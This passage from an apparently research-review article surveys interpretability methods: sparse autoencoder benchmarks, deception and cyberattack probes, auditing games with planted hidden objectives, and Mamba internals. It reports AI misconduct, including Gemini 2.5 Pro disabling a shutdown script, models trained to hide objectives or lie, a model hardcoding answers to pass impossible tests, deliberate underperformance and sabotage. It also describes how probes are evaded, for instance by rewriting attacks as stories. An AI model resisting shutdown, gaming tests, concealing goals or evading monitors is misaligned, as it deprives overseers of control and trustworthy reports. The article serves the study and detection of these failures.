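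This is good evidence that some autoencoder features steer well and that AxBench understated what they can do. It is weaker evidence about a typical named feature, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches from a dictionary of 131,000 features. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Their own topics seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Their method needs labelled data, which removes one of the main attractions of autoencoders. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and see it as more useful for research than for products.

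### How reliable the benchmark is

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, a set of eight measures, so that developers would not have to rely on reconstruction alone. One measure, RAVEL, edits features to make a model place Paris in Japan and checks whether the model still gives French as the language spoken there. Another, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data to identify professions, such as a set in which every doctor is male. It removes the features most associated with gender and measures whether the classifier improves. A third, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features for one profession and checks whether only the classifier for that profession gets worse.

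Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly worse than some rivals but did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity. Most of these comparisons rank autoencoders against each other. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods outperform autoencoders on several of the tasks, so a highly ranked autoencoder is not necessarily the best tool available.

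Some of the rankings are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. With 50 features removed, the average score on targeted probe perturbation was 0.094, but two single scores would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 features removed, scores on this measure and on spurious correlation removal got worse as the autoencoders trained, as if untrained ones were better. Chanin recommends abandoning both measures.

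Chanin then compared four similar Matryoshka designs, training each with three seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished the designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different design scored best with each seed. The most reliable measure of quality was a version of Kantamneni and colleagues' classification test with 113 datasets, where a difference of 0.008 was enough to distinguish two designs. These results weaken the case for Matryoshka autoencoders where it rests on the two faulty measures, but they don't affect the finding about absorption, which Chanin did not examine.

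### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Results like these led the DeepMind team to deprioritize autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, recommends more generally that research be judged by a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models where success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, largely trying to reduce reconstruction error, but could not say how low the error needed to be or what reducing it would make possible. The test on harmful requests was more informative because it could prove their prediction wrong.

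They also advise trying simple methods first. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

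A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model explicitly admits to lying. It would do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail against strategic deception. The near-perfect probe for harmful requests has a similar limitation, since the researchers chose the jailbreaks used to test it and nobody adapted an attack to evade it.

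Supporters of full reverse-engineering argue that important discoveries rarely come from work with a measurable goal. One person who replied to the DeepMind post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that comparisons with simpler methods affect which research survives. Interpretability methods have the extra burden of studying internals, but researchers judge them against methods that don't, so the field keeps whatever improves a score and may drop work that improves understanding. Despite their own negative results, Kantamneni and colleagues think it reasonable to keep working on more ambitious autoencoders, because future versions may succeed where current ones fail.

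The DeepMind team accepts much of this objection. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but say some should continue. They argue only that researchers already do too much of it because it appeals to them. They also count an attempt to explain a model as a proxy task if the explanation makes a falsifiable prediction. This partly answers the objection, since reverse-engineering can meet that standard without beating a linear probe at classification, but it does not help a researcher whose theory is years away from making a prediction.

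The two sides disagree less about what autoencoders are for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders may be worse than other methods at acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones. The DeepMind team likewise calls them a powerful tool for discovery and recommends building a labelled dataset once there is something specific to study. This fits most of the results above. Linear probes and difference in means need labelled examples of a concept, so they cannot reveal a problem nobody has thought to label. The question-mark feature, by contrast, pointed to a problem the researchers had overlooked.

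A discovery of this kind can hold even if the feature is not a unit that the model uses, because researchers can confirm it in other ways, here by counting question marks. But if an auditor finds no feature for deception, the autoencoder may have absorbed that feature into others or discarded the information, and another training run might have found it.

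## A clinical model whose internals detect hazards that its answers miss

The linear probes in the previous section detected harmful requests almost perfectly, but a model does not necessarily act on information that a probe can read from it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in medicine in *Interpretability without actionability*. Their probe separated dangerous patient messages from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, while the model's own answers identified only 45.1% of the dangers. They called the difference a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and action. They tried four ways of closing it by changing a model's internals, but none corrected more than a quarter of the missed hazards.

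### The cases and the probe

The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers. It was prompted to act as a triage assistant for Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and to identify whether a message contained any hazard that required action. A physician wrote 200 of the 400 messages, on problems such as anaphylaxis, drug interactions and overdoses. The other 200 were real patient messages without identifying details. Three physicians labelled every message and found 144 hazards.

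A script counted a hazard as detected if Qwen's free-text answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 harmless messages.

To build the probe, Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over each message at every layer and trained a simple classifier to predict the physicians' labels. They tested it on messages it had not been trained on. Layer 23 gave the best result, with an AUROC of 0.982. This is the same ranking measure used for the harmful-request probes, and guessing scores 0.5 on it.

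### What the 53 points measure

The gap is calculated by subtracting 45.1, the percentage of hazards the model's answers detected, from 98.2, the probe's AUROC, but these measures are on different scales. A fairer comparison uses the probe's accuracy at layer 23, which was 96.25%, or 15 errors in 400 cases. Even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, the probe would still have caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90%.

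The 45.1% is also too low. Qwen was advising a care coordinator, so it often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the list of phrases. When Basu and colleagues used a better list, Qwen's detection rate rose to 72.9% and their gap shrank to 25 points. Comparing detection rates instead puts the gap between 17 and 27 points. Some of that gap may still come from the scoring, because 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, and a sensible reply to a privacy problem doesn't have to recommend calling a doctor.

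The probe's score may also overstate how well it detects hazards. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that could only tell invented messages from real ones would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe also scored 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so it may rely largely on the message's vocabulary. The study doesn't include a classifier trained on word counts, which would have shown how much Qwen's processing adds.

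A gap probably exists, but it is much smaller than the headline figure of 53 points. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure as evidence that understanding may not translate into action, and describes it as a gap between internal representations and "output correction". But the figure compares the probe with Qwen's answers before anyone tried to correct them.

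Larger models show something similar, at least in their written reasoning. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested leading models on cancer cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, a model's reasoning mentioned the right next step but its final decision left it out.

### Four attempts to correct the answers

Basu and colleagues tried the first correction on another model, Steerling-8B, which scores 33,732 named medical concepts before answering and lets users overwrite the scores. They tried the other three on Qwen. One increased the activation of 20 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards. The other two added a direction to Qwen's activations, calculated as the average activation for hazards it had detected minus the average for hazards it had missed. Both of these are steering, although the paper calls one "activation patching".

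| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: set hazard concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: set random concepts to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise hazard features at layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
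| Qwen: random direction at layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling result looks like the effect of disturbing the model at random. The best setting for the hazard concepts switched them off, which is the opposite of what should help, and random concepts did about as well. The autoencoder result is hard to interpret because raising random features also changed nothing. The features may not matter, or the intervention may have been too weak to affect any answer. The autoencoder was also far less sparse than usual, averaging 1,455 active features per token.

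Steering at high strength did help Qwen. The random direction did not, but Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test one at strength 10. At strength 1, both steering methods lost as many correct detections as they gained. Basu and colleagues calculated the directions from the same hazards on which they then tested steering, so the gains might be smaller on new cases.

These interventions rarely turn a miss into a detection, but that doesn't show that Qwen ignores the hazard information. Qwen might use it but recommend urgent action only when several other conditions are also met.

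### Testing whether a model uses the information

A simplified case shows how a probe can be accurate and irrelevant at once. Suppose the probe reads an activation $h$ along a direction $w$, while the later layers respond only to a different direction $u$. Moving the activation along $w$ by an amount $\alpha$ changes what the later layers receive to

$$u \cdot (h + \alpha w) = u \cdot h + \alpha\,(u \cdot w)$$

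If the two directions are at right angles, $u \cdot w$ is zero and the output stays the same, however well $w$ separates hazardous messages from harmless ones. The two kinds of message differ in many ways, and the probe can use any of these differences. High selectivity does not rule this out, since it only makes it less likely that the probe has memorised its labels.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the information and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. With $w$ scaled to length 1, the simplest version removes the probe's direction from every activation:

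$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The original probe can no longer detect the property. A new probe may still find it along another direction, so the researcher removes that direction too and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. The model then finishes its computation from the altered activations. Because any removal does some damage, the researcher also removes the same number of random directions as a control. Elazar and colleagues found that, across the properties they tested in BERT, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the model relied on the property.

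The removal has to be complete and selective. If some of the information survives in a form that linear probes can't detect, the model may keep using it, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it was unimportant. If the removal also destroys other information, performance may drop for reasons unrelated to the property.

Basu and colleagues did not run this test on Qwen. It would involve removing the hazard direction and checking whether Qwen still detected the 65 hazards it had detected before. If it did, it must be relying on something else. If it missed them, and removing random directions did not have the same effect, then Qwen does use the information, and the remaining question would be why that information was not enough for it to detect the other 79 hazards.

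Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a related test on a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They ranked autoencoder features by how closely each one matched the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both lists. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. On statements they had not used for the ranking, the figures were closer, at 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. They chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so the larger effect is unsurprising. The test is more useful for showing that the features most closely aligned with an accurate probe had little effect on the model's answers.

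### A different standard for alarms

Basu and colleagues suggest that the probe could instead work as a separate monitor that flags messages for a person to review. It would not matter then whether Qwen uses the information, but the monitor would need error rates measured at a fixed threshold on the kind of input it will receive in use. Causal evidence, such as the removal test, is still needed to support a claim that Qwen missed an overdose *because* it failed to use its hazard representation.

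AUROC is not enough to evaluate an alarm, because it averages over all possible thresholds and an alarm has to use one. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects when AI agents falsify information, with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught 18.9%.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed a widely tested deception probe in 2025. They instructed a model to be honest or dishonest, showed it true statements, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold.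 After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

The probe did much worse on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie about something specific, such as whether they knew the user's gender. Its median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, was 0.85 on models prompted to lie but 0.52 on the trained models. Guessing scores 0.5. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe therefore still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat was no longer in the right place to separate them.

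The training data is another problem. The honest and dishonest examples differed only in the instruction, so the probe could learn to recognise something about the instruction instead of dishonesty. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with models playing characters such as a flat-earther. The probe's AUROC was 0.862 when true answers came from a normal assistant and false ones from the character. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, it fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. In another test, the model had to put its answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answers did so. The AUROC was 0.170, so the probe mostly rated the wrong answers as more truthful. An alarm based on such a probe could miss a lie that follows instructions and flag an honest answer that breaks them.

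The bracket test does not depend on whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying, which is debatable. Better training data also helped. von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the model had been told to answer incorrectly, and their new probe scored 0.976 on the shared character prompts. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts. These probes caught 94% of a model's lies about a hidden goal at a 3% false-positive rate, in a setting where Cooney and colleagues had found that probes performed poorly.

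### Why most alarms can be false

Even these error rates don't tell an operator how many alarms will be real. That also depends on the base rate, which is how common the problem is. If a share $p$ of conversations are deceptive, and the probe flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the honest ones, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

In a million conversations of which 1,000 are deceptive, a probe that catches 96% of deception with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 960 deceptive conversations and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. If only 100 of the conversations were deceptive, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. Even in the first case, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real, and *AgentDecept* shows how much a stricter threshold can reduce the number of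 detections.

Qwen's answers in the triage study show the same effect. Hazards made up 66% of the physician-written cases, and 62 of Qwen's 84 alarms on those cases were right. Hazards made up only 6% of the real messages, and only 3 of 21 alarms were right, even though Qwen flagged a much smaller share of the harmless messages there. A hospital that relied on the results from the physician-written cases would greatly overestimate how often alarms on real messages are right.

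A second check can remove most of the false alarms that a low base rate produces. Suppose a reviewer examines the 10,950 alarms, confirms 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. That leaves 864 real alarms and about 100 false ones. This assumes that the conversations that misled the probe are no more likely than others to mislead the reviewer, which may be optimistic.

### Probes for Gemini

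Google DeepMind has tested its probes in conditions close to actual use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They list 3,175 training prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. Because real attacks are rare, they set the detection threshold by treating a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

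They then tested the probe on inputs that differed from the training data in several ways.

| Test inputs | Similar inputs in training? | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | 0.7% flagged |
| Very long coding prompts | No | 1.23% flagged |
| Harmless short security questions | Yes | 6.71% flagged |
| Harmless security conversations | Yes | 11.48% flagged |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 2.41% missed |
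| Attacks inside very long prompts | No | 3.03% missed |
| Short attacks | Yes | 8.58% missed |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | 26.25% missed |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | 42.46% missed |

The probe's error rate depends on the kind of input. It flags little ordinary traffic but would flag a security professional's requests far more often, and an attacker who wraps a request in a story has a good chance of evading it. Whether an attack type appeared in the training data is also a poor predictor of failure, since the probe missed few of the unfamiliar jailbreaks but many of the familiar multi-turn attacks.

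A simple linear probe missed 99.13% of the attacks hidden in long prompts because it averages its score over every token. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token attack makes up about 0.01% of the tokens averaged. The probe in the table averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the signal.

Kramár and colleagues also tried sending cases to a language model when the probe was unsure. This produced fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone while using the language model on less than 10% of prompts, though the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They warn that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, so the error rates in the table could get worse once people try to evade the probe.

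## Tests on models whose hidden objective or mechanism is known

Google could count the cyberattacks its probe missed because it had prompts known to be attacks. Nobody has a collection of ordinary models known to have hidden objectives, so researchers train a secret behaviour into a model, or build a model around a chosen mechanism, and check whether a method finds it. They call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Hubinger and colleagues' code-writing model is an early example.

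### A hidden objective and four teams

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit systematic errors in reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. For example, if a reward model overrates answers that contain some irrelevant flourish, a language model can raise its score by adding the flourish, whether or not users want it.

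*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open replica based on Llama 3.3 70B that learned the objective from three kinds of training. Synthetic documents provided background, example conversations demonstrated the behaviour, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, taught the replica not to reveal what it was doing. Its behaviours include 52 ways of exploiting reward models, all serving the same goal.

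In the original game, four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active sparse autoencoder features, one of several techniques used in the game. Marks and colleagues also introduced a purely behavioural technique, which prompts the model to write the user's next message. The resulting text may include information that the model has learned to leave out of its replies as an assistant.

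The game showed that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal. It is weaker evidence about the value of examining the model's internals, because only four teams played and they used several techniques. The same people also can't play again once they know the answer.

### AuditBench

AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

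Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of good concealment alone or with a method called KTO, which also penalized confessions.

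An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Summaries from an automated red-teaming agent | No | 30.9% |
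| Many varied openings forced on the model's reply | No | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts to write the user's turn | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied texts to continue, without chat formatting | No | 58.0% |

The last three tools use a second language model to write the prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Much of the improvement therefore came from trying more inputs.

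Five tools that use model internals helped on the easiest models, in which Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference when the behaviour came from example conversations, and they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on the models trained with KTO.

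A tool can find the right evidence without helping the agent. One model wrote code that passed impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, autoencoder features raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14, and two of the behavioural tools raised it to 15.

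Shenoy and colleagues later reached 59% with an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. They trained one adapter across hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, then attached it to the AuditBench models. They compare the 59% with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses internals. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text continuation, which would reduce the adapter's lead to one point.

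The adapter needs access to the weights, but nobody has to understand them, because the auditor only reads what the model writes. When Shenoy and colleagues put 100 questions to the replica of Marks and colleagues' model, the adapter increased the number of habits revealed in its answers from 2 to 16 of the 52. One of the 16 had not been trained in directly. But the answers never revealed the model's main objective, which was to score well with reward models.

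### Circuits known in advance

Researchers can also test methods on a mechanism they chose. The most controlled way is to write a program and use a compiler such as Tracr to turn it into the weights of a small transformer, so that researchers know what each part does. Miller and colleagues used such transformers in their work on ablation. But compiled weights may be quite unlike learned weights. As a compromise, InterpBench trains networks to implement a known circuit.

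Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, combine one such network with four ordinary language models. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For the ordinary models nobody knows the true circuit, so the benchmark scores how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. If $m$ is the average logit difference, a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ has faithfulness

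$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A method has to propose circuits $C_k$ of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of the network's connections that the circuit may keep. The benchmark then calculates two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model. CMD (circuit-model distance) is 0 when circuits of every size match the model exactly, so leaving out components that work against the right answer increases it.

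For the network with the known circuit, the benchmark uses AUROC to measure how well a method ranks the true connections above the others.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | Indirect objects in GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
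| Gradient estimate in several steps, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate in several steps, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The gradient methods estimate the effects of patching each connection all at once, which takes much less compute than patching the connections one by one. Mueller and colleagues found that the version that varies the inputs did best overall on CPR and CMD, but on the known circuit it did worse than the version that uses average activations, which had a poor CMD on GPT-2. Patching connections one by one had the best CMD in the table but did worse than random scores on the known circuit.

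These columns come from different networks, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the slow patching method, so the reversal may not hold in general. But the reversal is still a reason not to treat a good CMD as proof that a method has found the true circuit. Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit for the same task was also faithful but incomplete.

The benchmark's second track uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can find a variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If the method has found it, replacing its value with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. On this test in Llama 3.1 8B, distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer 54% of the time on average across layers, compared with 47% for choosing among the ordinary dimensions of the activations and 38% for choosing among sparse autoencoder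 features.

Four teams submitted new methods to a competition on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging the scores of several circuit methods and from dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples. It gives no score on the known circuit for any of the new circuit methods, so the evidence shows progress only in matching behaviour. One team also found variables more accurately with nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues' proof is a reason for caution about that result, although the benchmark's private test uses new names for indirect objects.

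### Planted and natural behaviours

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Suppose researchers train a model to give hints about a secret word. An auditor can look for concepts that are active just before the model replies but appear nowhere in the conversation. Training on one narrow topic can leave that topic visible in the activations even when the prompt is about something else.

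Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easily a tool can find it. They gave small models, with about one billion weights, one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk by several methods and adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often, so differences in how easily a tool found the quirk were unlikely to come from differences in how often the models showed it.

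The most realistic method altered part of the data in the DPO stage of a model's original training, instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. Models trained this way were usually among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. Szablewski and colleagues also distilled the models with quirks by training new models on their outputs. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% in distilled ones. Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers had expected to hide a quirk, had no consistent effect.

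The best results also generally depended on comparing the model with a version from before the quirk was added, and auditors of leading models often have no such version. The models were tiny, their quirks were trivial, and natural objectives would not usually arise through distillation. But the experiment shows that a success rate measured on one kind of model with a planted quirk may not carry over to another kind.

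Shenoy and colleagues found a similar drop when a behaviour was already part of the model they started from. With their adapter, two AuditBench models described a newly added behaviour in 22% and 26% of responses, compared with 8% and 10% when the behaviour had been present throughout the adapter's training.

Tools have also been less useful on behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd responses to real users' prompts and tested what caused them. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". They then asked an AI agent to predict, from the original conversation, whether such a change would alter the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations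 in words had all helped in auditing games, but none improved the agent's predictions.

Both the task and the origin of the behaviour differ from those in an auditing game. An auditor in a game looks for something out of place, whereas here the cause was already in the prompt and the agent had to connect it to the response. The tools often detected the cause and the response, but their output almost never showed the connection. The agent also could not use steering or patching, because intervening would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

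One recent method does work on some natural behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share $p$ of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need fewer weights to show it everywhere. They measure

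$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour after training a share } p \text{ of the weights}}{\text{behaviour after training all of them}}$$

A large search had already found prompts that made an open Qwen model claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on. The auditor has to suspect a behaviour already, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

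### When a search finds nothing

Tests on known cases matter most when an audit of a new model finds nothing. Suppose a share $p$ of models have a hidden objective and a method finds it in a share $d$ of those. If the method never accuses a clean model, then

$$\text{share of passing models with a hidden objective} = \frac{p(1-d)}{1 - pd}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden objective.

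| Detection rate | Objectives missed | Models that pass | Passing models with a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84 | 984 | 8.5% |
| 58% | 42 | 942 | 4.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 905 | 0.6% |

The risk before the search was 10%. At a detection rate of 16%, roughly what activation oracles achieved on the distilled models, a clean result barely changes that risk. At 58%, the best rate in the AuditBench table, a clean result removes a little over half of it. Readers can't tell which row applies unless the detection rate is known.

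Repeating the search helps only if it does not keep missing the same models. A second independent search at 58% would cut the remaining risk to about 2%. But none of AuditBench's tools that use internals helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, so running several of them would have added little.

AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent must always make ten guesses. Shenoy and colleagues provide a partial estimate from another auditing game, in which ten earlier methods had failed to reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed. With the adapter attached, these models described such behaviour in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models that did not underperform. If an auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance that a model was deliberately underperforming, one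 response describing such behaviour would raise that probability to about 19%, and one response without it would lower it only to about 8%.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a blind test of Anthropic's own behavioural audit on three models they had trained to sabotage the company's work and two without that training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a human auditor who reviewed the results classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear examples were lost among thousands of transcripts.

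Catching three out of three saboteurs is encouraging, but a method that catches only 37% of them would still do so about one time in 20. Treutlein and colleagues also did not train these models to hide what they were doing or to recognize a test, so the result is only weak evidence of how often the same audit would miss a model that did either.

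## The state sink in Mamba and the transfer of methods to state-space models

A tool that works on one kind of planted behaviour may not work on another, and a new architecture is a bigger change. Almost every language model described so far is a transformer. State-space models such as Mamba have no attention heads, so researchers have to adapt their methods. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested whether a common way of locating a mechanism still works in Mamba. Researchers find the units that respond most strongly to something, ablate them, and call them the circuit if the model gets worse. This worked fairly well in the first version of Mamba, but in Mamba-2, ablating an almost entirely different set of units did at least as much damage.

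### How Mamba processes text

A transformer's attention heads can look back at every earlier token, so its memory of a text grows with the text. A state-space model keeps a running state of fixed size and updates it after each token. In simplified form,

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input from token $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. $\bar{A}_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $\bar{B}_t$ sets how much of the new token enters, and $C_t$ sets what the model reads from the state. $D$ lets the current token reach the output directly. Older state-space models used the same values for every token. Mamba calculates most of them from the token, which lets it store some tokens and ignore others.

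The timestep $\Delta_t$ has the most influence over what the state keeps. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMAMBA*, give the standard formulas:

$$\bar{A} = e^{\Delta A}, \qquad \bar{B} = (\Delta A)^{-1}\big(e^{\Delta A} - I\big)\,\Delta B$$

Suppose the state is a single number, with $A = -1$ and $B = 1$. The update becomes

$$h_t = e^{-\Delta_t}\, h_{t-1} + \big(1 - e^{-\Delta_t}\big)\, x_t$$

A large timestep overwrites most of the state. The state keeps 90% of its old value at a timestep of 0.1 but only 5% at a timestep of 3, where the new token supplies the other 95%. To get the timestep, the model calculates a number from the token, adds a learned bias, and applies a function that makes the result positive.

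Mamba-1 calculates a separate timestep for each channel (one coordinate of the vector inside a layer). The version with 2.8 billion weights has 5,120 channels per layer. Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads and calculates one timestep per head, so a head can't overwrite the memory in one of its channels while preserving the memory in another. The version with 2.7 billion weights has 80 heads per layer.

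Mamba has no attention pattern to read, but researchers can calculate a substitute. Applying the update repeatedly shows how much token $s$ contributes to the output at a later token $t$:

$$M_{t,s} = C_t \left(\prod_{k=s+1}^{t} \bar{A}_k\right) \bar{B}_s$$

In the one-number example, a single token with a timestep of 3 cuts the contribution of everything before it to 5%. Unlike attention weights, these weights don't have to add up to one, and Mamba-1 has a separate matrix of them for every channel. A version with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 2,048 channels, which makes nearly 100,000 matrices for each text. The matrices describe only the running state. Pitorro and Treviso (2025) point out in *LATIM* that each layer also mixes neighbouring tokens, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a gate.

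### What Jiang and Zhang tested

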